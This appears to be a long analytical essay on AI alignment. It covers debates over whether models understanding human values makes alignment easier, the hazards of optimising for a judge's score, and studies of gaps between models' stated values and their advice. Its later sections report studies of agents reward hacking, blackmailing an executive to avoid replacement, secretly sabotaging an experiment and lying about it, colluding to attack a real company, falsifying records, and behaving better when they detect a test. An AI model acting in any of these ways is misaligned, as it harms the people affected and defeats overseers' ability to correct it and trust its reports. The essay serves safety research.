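The comparison understates what a built-in judge can do. A stranger on the telephone knows nothing about the plan, needs minutes for each question and may not understand the answers if the plan is complicated. A judge based on the same model as the agent has the same knowledge and can check every step. If an agent is managing the father's money, a second copy of the model could review every payment, which no lawyer will do by telephone.

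But the judge will probably miss whatever the agent missed, since they share a model. And even if the judge is easy to build, the agent may work merely towards a high score rather than towards what the judge is meant to measure. A built-in judge is therefore useful for supervision, more so than MIRI's comparison implies, but it doesn't give the agent the right goals.

### How much information the goal requires

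In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that the point of his old essay is how many bits of information must get into a system's preferences before it would give you what you want if it had enormous power. He uses 13,333 bits as an example and thinks the true figure is between a hundred and a billion. The essay does not address how hard it is to put those bits there, and is consistent with people typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

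One counter-argument is that the number of bits needed to specify human values depends on what the system already knows. Let K(V) be the length of the shortest program that produces a description V of human values from scratch, and let K(V | W) be the length of the shortest program that does so with access to W, the system's model of the world. K(V | W) can be far smaller than K(V). For example, the text of a novel takes up a few million bits, but a number that identifies the novel in a library of a million books takes only about 20, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20. Similarly, if a language model already contains an accurate concept of what is good for people, its developers only need to point to that concept rather than spell it out.

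This seriously weakens any argument that alignment is difficult simply because values are complex. It is still difficult to pick out the right concept, because many wrong ones have equally short descriptions. For example, "whatever the raters will approve of" is also easy to specify for a system that knows a lot about raters. Suppose, for illustration, that training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit halves a goal's probability. If approval takes 20 bits to specify and welfare takes 30, approval starts with an advantage of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Only examples in which approval and welfare differ can reduce that advantage. If each such example favoured welfare by 2 to 1, it would take ten to make the two goals equally likely. Nobody has measured these lengths in a real model, and training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows why a short description of welfare isn't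 enough to make it the goal a system learns.

A pointer can also stop working when the AI's world model changes. Soares imagines developers who want an AI to produce diamond and define diamond in terms of carbon atoms. The AI then adopts a better theory of physics, in which protons, neutrons and electrons are basic and atoms no longer appear. Unless it works out that a nucleus with six protons is what the developers meant by carbon, its goal no longer refers to anything.

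Language models have most affected Bensinger's point about timing. He assumed that developers would have to set an AI's goals before it understood human values well. A participant in the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2024 comment replied that AI has gained this understanding before lethal capability, so developers can now use that understanding as a target in training. MIRI's side has conceded that it didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early. But it considers this good news small compared with the bad news that AI came through deep learning, whose internal workings are very hard to inspect.

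### Present judgements and idealised ones

People in this dispute use "human values" in two senses. The first is what people judge good when you ask them now. The second is what they would judge good if they knew more, thought longer and heard the best arguments. Yudkowsky calls a collective version of the second "coherent extrapolated volition".

The daughter might say today that her father belongs in a care home. She might say the opposite after visiting him there for a year and reading what such moves do to people like him. A language model can estimate her present opinion fairly well. There is no known correct answer against which to check an estimate of her idealised opinion, and people who reflect carefully may still disagree.

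Barnett's claim is much more plausible for present judgements. Soares replied that the hard part was always finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when a very powerful system pursues them, rather than knowing that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He thinks careful people could find such concepts indirectly, by describing a process of reflection for the system to consult. But if that process consulted a language model's imitation of a human, small flaws in how the model reasons about ethics could grow into large differences in the outcome.

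Having a machine work out our idealised values is also risky. Soares points out that a powerful search for arguments that would change our minds might find some that are extremely persuasive but wrong. We couldn't fix this by labelling arguments as valid or invalid, because whoever labelled such an argument could be persuaded by it and label it valid.

Barnett has a good answer to this reply, which is that MIRI didn't recommend starting with idealised values. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* argues that an AI limited to particular tasks might be easier to make safe than one that pursues long-term goals on its own, partly because it can ask the user questions as it works. Yudkowsky has also said that by solving alignment he means something as modest as building an AI that doesn't kill everyone. Neither aim requires a complete theory of what is good. For a limited task, the system mostly needs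 to know which side effects people would object to, and ordinary moral opinion covers a lot of that.

Separating the two senses resolves much of the disagreement about GPT-4. The remaining disagreement is about whether ordinary judgement is good enough when a system uses it to choose among plans no person would have thought of.

### What happens when a system optimises for a judge's score

A judge can be good at scoring typical options and still be a poor target for a system that searches for the highest score. Suppose an agent draws up n plans for the father's care and a model scores each of them. Let the score be

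S = V + E

where V is the plan's true value and E is the judge's error. Assume that both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and are independent of each other. Scores and true values then have a correlation of 0.71, which would be a respectable result on most tests.

The agent picks the plan with the highest score. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is real:

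E[V | S] = S / 2

The chosen plan therefore has an expected true value of about 2.3. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of plans.

| Number of plans | Expected score of the chosen plan | Its expected true value | Expected value with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Under these assumptions an imperfect judge is well worth having. A plan chosen at random has an expected value of 0, and searching more plans keeps raising the expected value of the one the judge picks. But the judge's score also overstates that plan's true value by more, on average by 1.1 with ten plans and by 3.4 with a million.

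This favorable result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Suppose they instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar bell shape but is heavy-tailed, so very large errors are much more common. The largest of 1,000 errors is then typically in the hundreds, while true values still seldom go above 3. The plan with the highest score is therefore almost always the one with the largest error. Because errors are independent of true value, that plan is about as good as one picked at random, with an expected true value of less than 0.01. The judge would still have helped with only ten plans, so in this case searching more plans makes the outcome worse.

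Nobody knows whether the errors of language-model judges have heavy tails. The errors probably look harmless on ordinary plans, because people have seen such plans before and the training data covers them, but a powerful search goes beyond ordinary plans. Soares discusses a proposal that Hibbard made in 2001 and later withdrew, to train a system to recognise happiness from faces and voices and then have an AI maximise what it recognises. Such a recogniser could be very accurate on real people, but the highest score would come from making vast numbers of animatronic figures that mimic happiness, which nobody would have thought to include in the test set. These figures also have less value than an average outcome, so the error isn't independent of value, and optimising would do harm.

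Ordinary search methods could also exploit the errors that current judges make. Huang found that wording can tip a close verdict, so an agent that tried many descriptions of the same plan would tend to find one that wins approval, even if it didn't intend to deceive.

Better moral judgement doesn't help if the judge has the wrong facts. In another of Soares's examples, an operator wants a friend taken into hiding. The system could leave the friend somewhere dangerous, use the money it saved to improve the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. A judge who trusts the report may prefer this to an honest rescue. An agent that looks after the father and writes its own progress reports could mislead its judge in the same way.

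One remedy is to search less hard. The agent could collect 1,000 plans of the kind a careful person might propose and choose at random among the ten with the highest scores. With normally distributed errors, this lowers the expected true value only from 2.3 to about 1.9. No type of plan becomes more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it was to be proposed, so if one proposal in a million is a disaster that the judge can't detect, the chance of choosing it is at most one in 10,000. This also answers part of Yudkowsky's thought experiment. Rescues from burning buildings are far more common than explosions that throw people clear, so a device that only moderately favoured distance would probably send a firefighter.

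The remedy stops the agent from finding brilliant plans that no careful person would propose, and small risks still add up over many decisions. When errors are heavy-tailed, the remedy limits rare disasters but doesn't recover the lost gain. Soares considers limited optimisation promising but leaves it outside the scope of his paper.

### What would change each side's mind

The two sides haven't converged since 2023. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still argue that training an AI to behave well doesn't determine what it will end up wanting. Research on models' moral verdicts, such as Huang's, is mainly evidence about how well models judge, and it supports Barnett's second step better in clear cases than in close ones.

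In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2024 comment, a critic asked whether either of two observations would contradict his theory. The first is a model about as capable as a very able person that can pursue goals over several months, generally does what users intend, and lets them switch it off or modify it. The second is an economy in which AI has automated much of scientific research and produced advanced nanotechnology, and people are still alive. The critic also asked at what level of capability the predicted failures should begin. This is a reasonable question, since a theory that always places the failures just above the current level can't be refuted. MIRI's side can reply that an AI that only pretends to be controllable would also let people switch it off until it could resist successfully. But then they should say what evidence would distinguish such an AI from one that really is controllable.

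MIRI's side has suggested tests of its own. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. If the model came up with an indirect approach on its own, such as extrapolated volition, that would be some evidence that it can think deeply about which goals are worth pursuing. Another participant who shares MIRI's main concern said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't talk into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

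Barnett's side should become less optimistic if models that judge outcomes well turn out to pursue something else when they act. Experiments in which models break rules they can state are early evidence of this kind. Barnett's side should also worry if a model's judgement gets worse as it chooses among more options, which researchers could test with present-day systems. An agent would write 10, then 1,000, then 100,000 plans for the same task, and a model would score the plans and choose the best in each round. People who hadn't seen the scores would then investigate how the chosen plans turned out and rate them. If the ratings kept rising along with the scores, that would be good evidence that a language model can serve as a value function for tasks like this one. If the scores rose while the ratings fell, Soares would be right that a judge can answer everyday moral questions well and still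 be unsafe to optimise for.

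## Whether models' advice follows the values they state

The value-action gap is the difference between the values a model states and those its advice or actions express. A simple way to check for it is to ask a model which values matter in a situation, then ask for advice on the same situation. For example, a model might state that a father's freedom to run his own life deserves weight, then give his daughter a page on obtaining legal control over him that never mentions that freedom. If the gap is large, a test of a model's stated values is a poor guide to the advice people will get. An "action" in this research is usually a chosen option or a piece of advice, which is less serious than an agent breaking a rule it can state.

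### Multiple-choice tests

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 values from Schwartz's work. For each combination, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. In two separate tasks, seven models then rated how much they agreed with the value, as if they came from the country in question, and chose between the two actions.

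The models' stated positions on values conflicted with the actions they chose in only 14% to 19% of cases. F1 scores for agreement between the two tasks ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, while random answers would score about 0.3. F1 here measures agreement on the "disagree" answers, which make up only 20% to 30% of the total, so a model can score low even when most of its answers match. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers matched in 81% of cases, but in 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches it disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expresses it. In most of its mismatches, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with a value and then didn't choose the action that expresses it.

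Some matches are due to chance. If a model agreed 75% of the time in each task and its answers to the two tasks were unrelated, they would still match in 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). The match rates of 81% to 86% are higher than that, so a model's stated values help predict its choices.

Flaws in the test itself could account for a good part of the mismatches. In one case, a model disagreed with "social power" in the context of work in India and then chose an action in which someone makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Many people who dislike domination would call that ordinary management. Annotators from nine countries checked 90 of the actions and judged that 12% did not reflect the intended stance.

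People don't always choose in line with their stated values either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 47 Americans. (A different Huang wrote the yes–no study.) Both groups filled in a standard values questionnaire and then chose among actions in dilemmas from Reddit, where each of four options expressed a different value. The correlation between stated and chosen values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation is across only ten values, so either could have arisen by chance, and the difference between them means little.

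The models' average choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with the people's, which suggests that the choices depended largely on which options were sensible. In one dilemma, a mother is upset that her ex-partner will take their son to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. She can propose a meeting to clarify what they agreed, or remind him of the family traditions they meant to uphold. Somebody who cares a lot about tradition may still find that reminder useless.

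Huang and colleagues also asked four models to pick the option that best expressed a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. When the models had to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, they picked that option less often, by up to 6.6 percentage points. Huang and colleagues interpret this drop as a failure to act on a value the model can recognise. But real people who value achievement don't always take the ambitious option, so the lower score could also reflect realistic role-play.

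### How VALDI works

Multiple-choice tests can't show what a model would write if it were free to give any advice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, by Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (the same Shen), tests this with a framework called VALDI:

1. The researchers took 1,194 situations from six existing datasets and had GPT-4o rewrite them as 4,941 casual requests for advice. The requests imply values without naming them.
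2. For each request, the model under test states whether advice to this user should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values (+1), stay neutral on it (0) or discourage it (−1).
3. The model answers the request at once. Separately, it answers after writing out four steps of reasoning.
4. The two-stage judge described earlier labels the values in each answer in the same way. A value that the answer doesn't touch counts as 0.

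Rakshit and colleagues then compare the stated values with those in the advice. Their main score is macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for encouraged, neutral and discouraged values. They also calculate a distance:

D = (1 / 2K) · Σ |vₖ − aₖ|

K is the number of values (ten), vₖ is the model's stated label for the k-th value, and aₖ is the label of its advice. The two labels for each value can differ by at most 2, so dividing by 20 puts the distance between 0 and 1.

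Suppose a man asks whether he should join a friend on a motorcycle tour. The model states that its advice should encourage self-direction, security and benevolence, and be neutral on the other seven values. It then advises him to stay at home because the roads are dangerous and a thrill isn't worth an injury. The judge finds that this advice supports security, discourages stimulation, and is neutral on the other eight values.

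| Value | Stated | In the advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Security | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Benevolence | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stimulation | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| The other six | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences add up to 3, so the distance is 3/20, or 0.15. The macro-F1 for this one answer would be 0.43, since the F1 scores are 0.5 for encouraged values, 0.8 for neutral ones and 0 for discouraged ones. An answer can therefore score this low even with seven matches out of ten.

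### What happened when models reasoned first

On the full set, GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered at once and 0.422 when it reasoned first. The researchers ran three other models on 500 of the requests, and the table compares all four on that subset.

| Model | Answer at once | Answer after reasoning | Change | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | −0.038 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | +0.021 | 0.307 |
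| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | −0.045 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | −0.043 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than random labels, but three did worse with reasoning than without it. The Gemini model improved, though the paper's appendix calls it "3.1 Flash Lite", so it isn't certain which Gemini model this was. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. With reasoning, GPT-4o's average distance on the full set rose from 0.169 to 0.179, or one extra point of difference, like those in the table above, for every five answers. Based on the values GPT-4o stated, an answer that expressed no values would have an average distance of about 0.24, so its advice does follow its stated values to some extent.

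Rakshit and colleagues use "pseudo-deliberation" for text that looks like principled reasoning but doesn't lead to advice that matches the model's stated values. They find that much of the loss occurs between the reasoning and the final answer. Adding up their counts for GPT-4o shows that 53% of the values in its reasoning were missing from its advice. Security carried over to the advice in 68% of cases, but power and stimulation in only 17%. They suggest that post-training may favour considerations that sound safe and socially acceptable.

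However, considering a value and then leaving it out of the answer is a normal part of deliberation. GPT-4o's stated position was neutral on stimulation in 76% of the requests and almost never favored encouraging power, so dropping these values often brought its advice closer to what it had stated. The omission of benevolence is better evidence of a problem, because GPT-4o favored encouraging it in 82% of the requests, but when benevolence came up in the reasoning, it was missing from the answer about half the time.

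*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis, "moral ventriloquism": alignment training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to such reasoning. Neither hypothesis implies that reasoning is harmful in general. In the yes–no experiments described earlier, more reasoning reduced the largest biases. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) argues that longer reasoning helps a model choose the answers that fit its target values, with diminishing returns. Reasoning could well make a model's verdicts more stable and still move its advice further from the values it listed beforehand.

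### Repairing the answer or the reasoning

If the reasoning controls the advice, correcting the reasoning should correct the advice. Rakshit and colleagues tested this with a system of several models. One model compares the values in a text with the stated ones and lists those that are missing, overemphasised or reversed. A second turns the list into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. One version of the system rewrites only the final answer, another repairs the reasoning and then generates a new answer, and a combined version repairs the reasoning first and then the answer if necessary.

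| GPT-4o on 500 requests | Macro-F1 without repair | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the final answer | 0.451 | 0.539 | 0.577 |
| Repairing the reasoning | 0.432 | 0.431 | 0.444 |
| Both | 0.432 | 0.533 | 0.521 |

Correcting the reasoning hardly changed the score. This is the paper's best evidence for pseudo-deliberation, because it suggests that the advice depended only weakly on the reasoning before it. Rewriting the answer worked better because no later step could undo the correction.

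The comparison also favours rewriting the answer because the repair system uses the same judge that produces the final score. The system can revise an answer until that judge detects the right values in it, which is a small-scale case of optimising for a judge's score.

The researchers had people compare answers without knowing which system had produced them, using 60 requests per comparison. Leaving out ties, people preferred the answers rewritten once to the originals 68% of the time, so the improvement isn't only in the judge's scores. After a second round of rewriting, which raised the judge's score further, the preference rate was 65%. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the second round had no visible benefit for human readers. People preferred the answers with repaired reasoning in 57% to 60% of comparisons, which is too close to half to be strong evidence with so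 few requests.

The annotators chose the answer that better demonstrated the stated values, which isn't necessarily the better advice. A rewritten reply to the man with the motorcycle might add that the decision is his and that he should let his friend down gently. Those additions would raise the score, but the advice would still be to stay at home.

### How much of the gap is real

VALDI counts an answer as neutral on a value if it expresses no stance on that value, and this accounts for much of the gap. GPT-4o endorsed encouraging benevolence in 82% of the requests, but only about 25% of its reasoned answers expressed any stance on benevolence. In at least 70% of the cases where it endorsed benevolence, its answer therefore expressed no stance on it. Good advice often leaves an endorsed value unstated. If the daughter asks which gas alarm to buy for her father, a helpful answer names one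 and explains how to fit it, without discussing how much she cares about him.

The judge's definitions also widen the gap. In the first step, the model works with Schwartz's standard definition of benevolence. The judge counts benevolence only when the recommendation clearly puts the welfare of a specific close person first, and its instructions exclude general kindness and any value it is unsure about. A model can therefore endorse benevolence and give considerate advice that the judge does not count as benevolent.

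GPT-4o labelled benevolence as a value to discourage in only 0.3% of the requests, but the "discouraged" label determines a third of that value's macro-F1. This helps explain why benevolence scored 0.249 when the model answered at once, below the overall score for random labels.

Expressing a value is also different from recommending something because of it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 study of how people rely on AI advisers, uses replies that recommend the same option but appeal to different values. A judge model correctly identified the value in 68 of 72 replies and the recommended option in 71. Because the value a reply appeals to can change while the recommendation stays the same, a model could close the measured gap between the values it states and those its advice expresses by changing its justifications while giving everyone the same advice as before.

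The judge's labels only partly match those of human annotators (the kappa of 0.62 mentioned earlier), which lowers every score, so even perfectly consistent advice would score below 1. These errors would make reasoning look harmful only if reasoned answers were harder to label. That could explain part of the drop, because the judge has to mark a value as neutral when an answer mainly weighs up options, and a model that has just written four steps of reasoning may give a more balanced answer.

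The four models are also weaker than the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and two of the others have only 8 billion parameters. Filling in four steps on request differs from the extended reasoning that developers now train into their leading systems. The results are good evidence that written reasoning does not guarantee consistent advice, but they don't show how large the gap is in current systems.

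### Consistent with whose values?

A model can follow its stated values perfectly and still give the user bad advice. For example, a model might state that advice to the daughter should encourage tradition and conformity, and then tell her to do whatever her relatives expect. Its distance would be 0, even if she had written that she and her father have never cared what the family thinks. Another model might state the wrong values but take her remark into account in its answer, and it would get a worse VALDI score for the mismatch.

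Conflicts between values are common when people ask for advice, although such requests are a small part of what chatbots do. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined the opening messages of 10,000 English conversations and classified 92 as requests for advice. In 23 of the 92, two values central to the request came from different parts of Schwartz's circle. At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 2,300 such conflicts, not counting those that emerge later.

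The user's values can also change while she talks to the model. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed real dilemmas with a language model instructed not to advocate values or recommend an action. Their priorities still shifted temporarily towards personally focused values, such as independence and success. If researchers asked the daughter only after the conversation whether the advice fitted her values, her answer might partly reflect the model's influence on those values.

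## Models that break rules they can state

When working as agents, some models have broken rules they could state, which goes further than leaving an endorsed value out of their advice. Suppose the daughter tells an agent never to pay anything from her father's account without asking her. The agent might repeat the rule and explain that it protects him, then pay a late bill without asking her to finish the job.

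This counts as understanding without adherence only if the agent knew it was breaking the rule. It may instead have misread its instructions, been playing a character, or believed that nothing in the situation was real. Training may also have rewarded finished jobs so consistently that the agent learned to finish them by any available means. In that case, the agent could still have known it was breaking the rule, and its training would explain why it did so.

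### Cheating on programming tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Early cases seemed to come from ignorance. For example, an AI that reward-hacked the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating that ignorance doesn't explain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave programming and research tasks to OpenAI's o3, which sometimes tampered with the scoring or looked up the expected answer. It did so in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and about 30% of runs on a second set, including every run of one task. In the second set, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may also have suggested it.

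After o3 had produced one of these plans, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so part of its cheating may have been honest error. Because METR asked after the plan was made, the answers show that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked, but they don't show whether it had noticed the conflict while planning.

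A second experiment partly fills this gap. METR gave o3 a task with different wordings of the prompt, some telling it to solve the task in the intended way and others telling it not to cheat, and ran each wording 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* separately tested five models and found that o3 cheated the most, often after being told not to.

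o3 may have treated the tasks as puzzles in which unconventional solutions are welcome, and METR concedes that the version with real-world stakes was contrived enough for the model to notice. But a player who has just been told not to cheat can't easily appeal to the spirit of the game. METR's own explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns high scores, and that its tasks resemble this kind of training more than they resemble the conversations in which models learn to follow instructions. The people who tried the same tasks were paid for good scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They had easier ways to cheat, though, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

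### Blackmail in a simulated company

Agentic misalignment is Anthropic's term for a model deliberately choosing a harmful act, for example to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main experiment, the model's instructions were to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was abandoning this aim, that an executive would replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

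Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80, and GPT-4o in 15. Llama 4 Maverick never did with this prompt, but a small addition to it raised the rate to 12%. In a different scenario, with a conflict over goals but no threat of replacement, all 16 models leaked confidential documents, at rates from 4% to 100%. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone and one leaked documents in a single run.

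The models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that what they were doing was wrong. Grok 3 Beta called using the affair "risky and unethical" and then argued that it might be the most effective option. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4 explicit rules against endangering people, using personal affairs as leverage and disclosing confidential information. With these rules, it still blackmailed the executive in 37% of runs, down from 96%, and leaked information in 75%, down from 96%.

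Confusion explains some of this. A few models invented rules for themselves, such as an ethical framework that permits self-preservation. Anthropic had also deliberately removed the honest alternatives and placed the affair next to the news of the shutdown, so the models may have inferred that they were supposed to use the affair.

There is now better evidence for role-play. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model takes the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do. If so, a developer could improve the model's behaviour by changing its expectations about how AIs behave. The explanation matters less to the executive, because an agent playing a villain still sends the threat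 if it is connected to a real email account.

### Later models and new scenarios

In *Teaching Claude why*, the link blogger skybrian quotes Anthropic as saying that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Opus 4.5's 0% blackmail rate is more impressive because it did not have that training, although the data for models trained after June 2025 may include descriptions of the test.

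Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote new scenarios. In one, a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment because it would remove another model's ability to say that it withdraws consent. The project lead tells the agent that the decision is final. They ran this 20 times with each of 12 models:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.
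- The other 11 models interfered secretly only once in 220 runs.
- Open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 changed or blocked the experiment without permission and told the team in 13 of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 7.

In one of the secret cases, Gemini reasoned beforehand that open resistance would fail, then reported that the experiment had succeeded. It told the truth only when the lead asked direct questions, admitting that it "actively hid" its actions to avoid detection. Gemini planned the concealment before acting, which is stronger evidence of knowledge than o3's answers. It also put its concern for the other model above honesty and the lead's authority, so a test of whether it cares about anything ethical would have missed the problem.

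In a second scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder mislead his investors about a $35,000 payment to himself. It never wrote that it was concealing fraud and may not have noticed. In another run, it pointed out that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. This shows that the model could recognise the deception, but not that it did so in the first run. There, it may have failed to apply what it knew rather than decided to ignore it.

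Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates don't show which model is safest.

### When cheating changes the measurement

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

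The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol knew it was misbehaving is less direct than the evidence for o3. METR reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's own records include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Concealment suggests that the model expected somebody to object. But METR didn't publish any questions to the model like those it had asked o3, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, though it says the review didn't change its conclusions.

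METR is somewhat reassured that this misconduct was open, because that suggests OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A drop in cheating is therefore ambiguous unless the developer can show that its monitoring still works.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The instructions allowed only one approach to each task, and many of the tasks were impossible by accident. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could get a passing score.

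METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes from the transcripts that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring and 21 in helping the group. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data also expressed interest in falsifying records of their own actions. Where METR saw reasons for this, the agents aimed to fool an automated scorer, not people.

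At least one agent refused to join. In a LessWrong forum comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious. Others may have taken requests from fellow agents for legitimate instructions, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases. That would help explain why they joined, but it doesn't remove the evidence that they knew the limits. Being in a test doesn't remove it either, because the company they attacked was not part of the test.

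The counts are less certain than they look. METR had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. Both problems would probably make the agents look better than they were. METR also did not check the classification of motives in detail.

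### Teaching models the reasons

These cases fit MIRI's claim that knowing what people value doesn't make a system pursue it. But training can make a system more likely to act on that knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Approximate size in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
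|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with its ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

The AI does the right thing in both of the 30-million-token sets, so its choice can't explain the large difference between them. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons given for the choice. The advice examples support this, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to discuss it well. To produce these examples, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, misconduct rose to 19%, so most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers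 rather than the subject of the examples.

Still, an answer with better reasoning may also be better in other ways, such as showing more care about rules in general. Giving the model the same answers, with sound reasons in one set and irrelevant ones in another, would isolate the effect of reasons more cleanly than this experiment does.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution. The versions that recalled its content better tended to blackmail less. This is close to direct evidence that understanding and adherence can go together, though more training on the documents could have improved both without one causing the other. The researchers also found a gap, even in Opus 4.5, between what models report as Claude's beliefs and what they report as their own. A model may therefore learn what values Claude is supposed to have without fully adopting them.

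Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* recommends combining principles with demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. This limit matters for the cheating cases, because a model can learn good reasons for honesty in one part of its training and still be rewarded for cheating in another.

OpenAI uses a related method called deliberative alignment. Developers let a model reason with the written safety rules in its prompt, then train it on that reasoning with the rules removed, so that it has to recall them. In a later stage, a judge model with access to the rules rewards its answers. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported using this method to reduce covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate of covert actions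 fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested will look safer in tests than it is in use. Anthropic ran a version of the blackmail scenario 500 times, asking Claude Opus 4 to decide before acting whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the 107 runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the 324 runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the restraint, because what a model writes may not be what it believes, and the runs it called real may have differed in other ways.

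It does show how large the distortion could be. If a model recognises a fraction q of tests, the measured rate of misconduct is

m = q · t + (1 − q) · r

where t is the rate when it recognises a test and r the rate when it doesn't. OpenAI and Apollo Research saw recognition of tests rise from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. With Anthropic's figures for t and r, the same rise would lower the measured rate from 54% to 45%, although the model would behave no better in real use.

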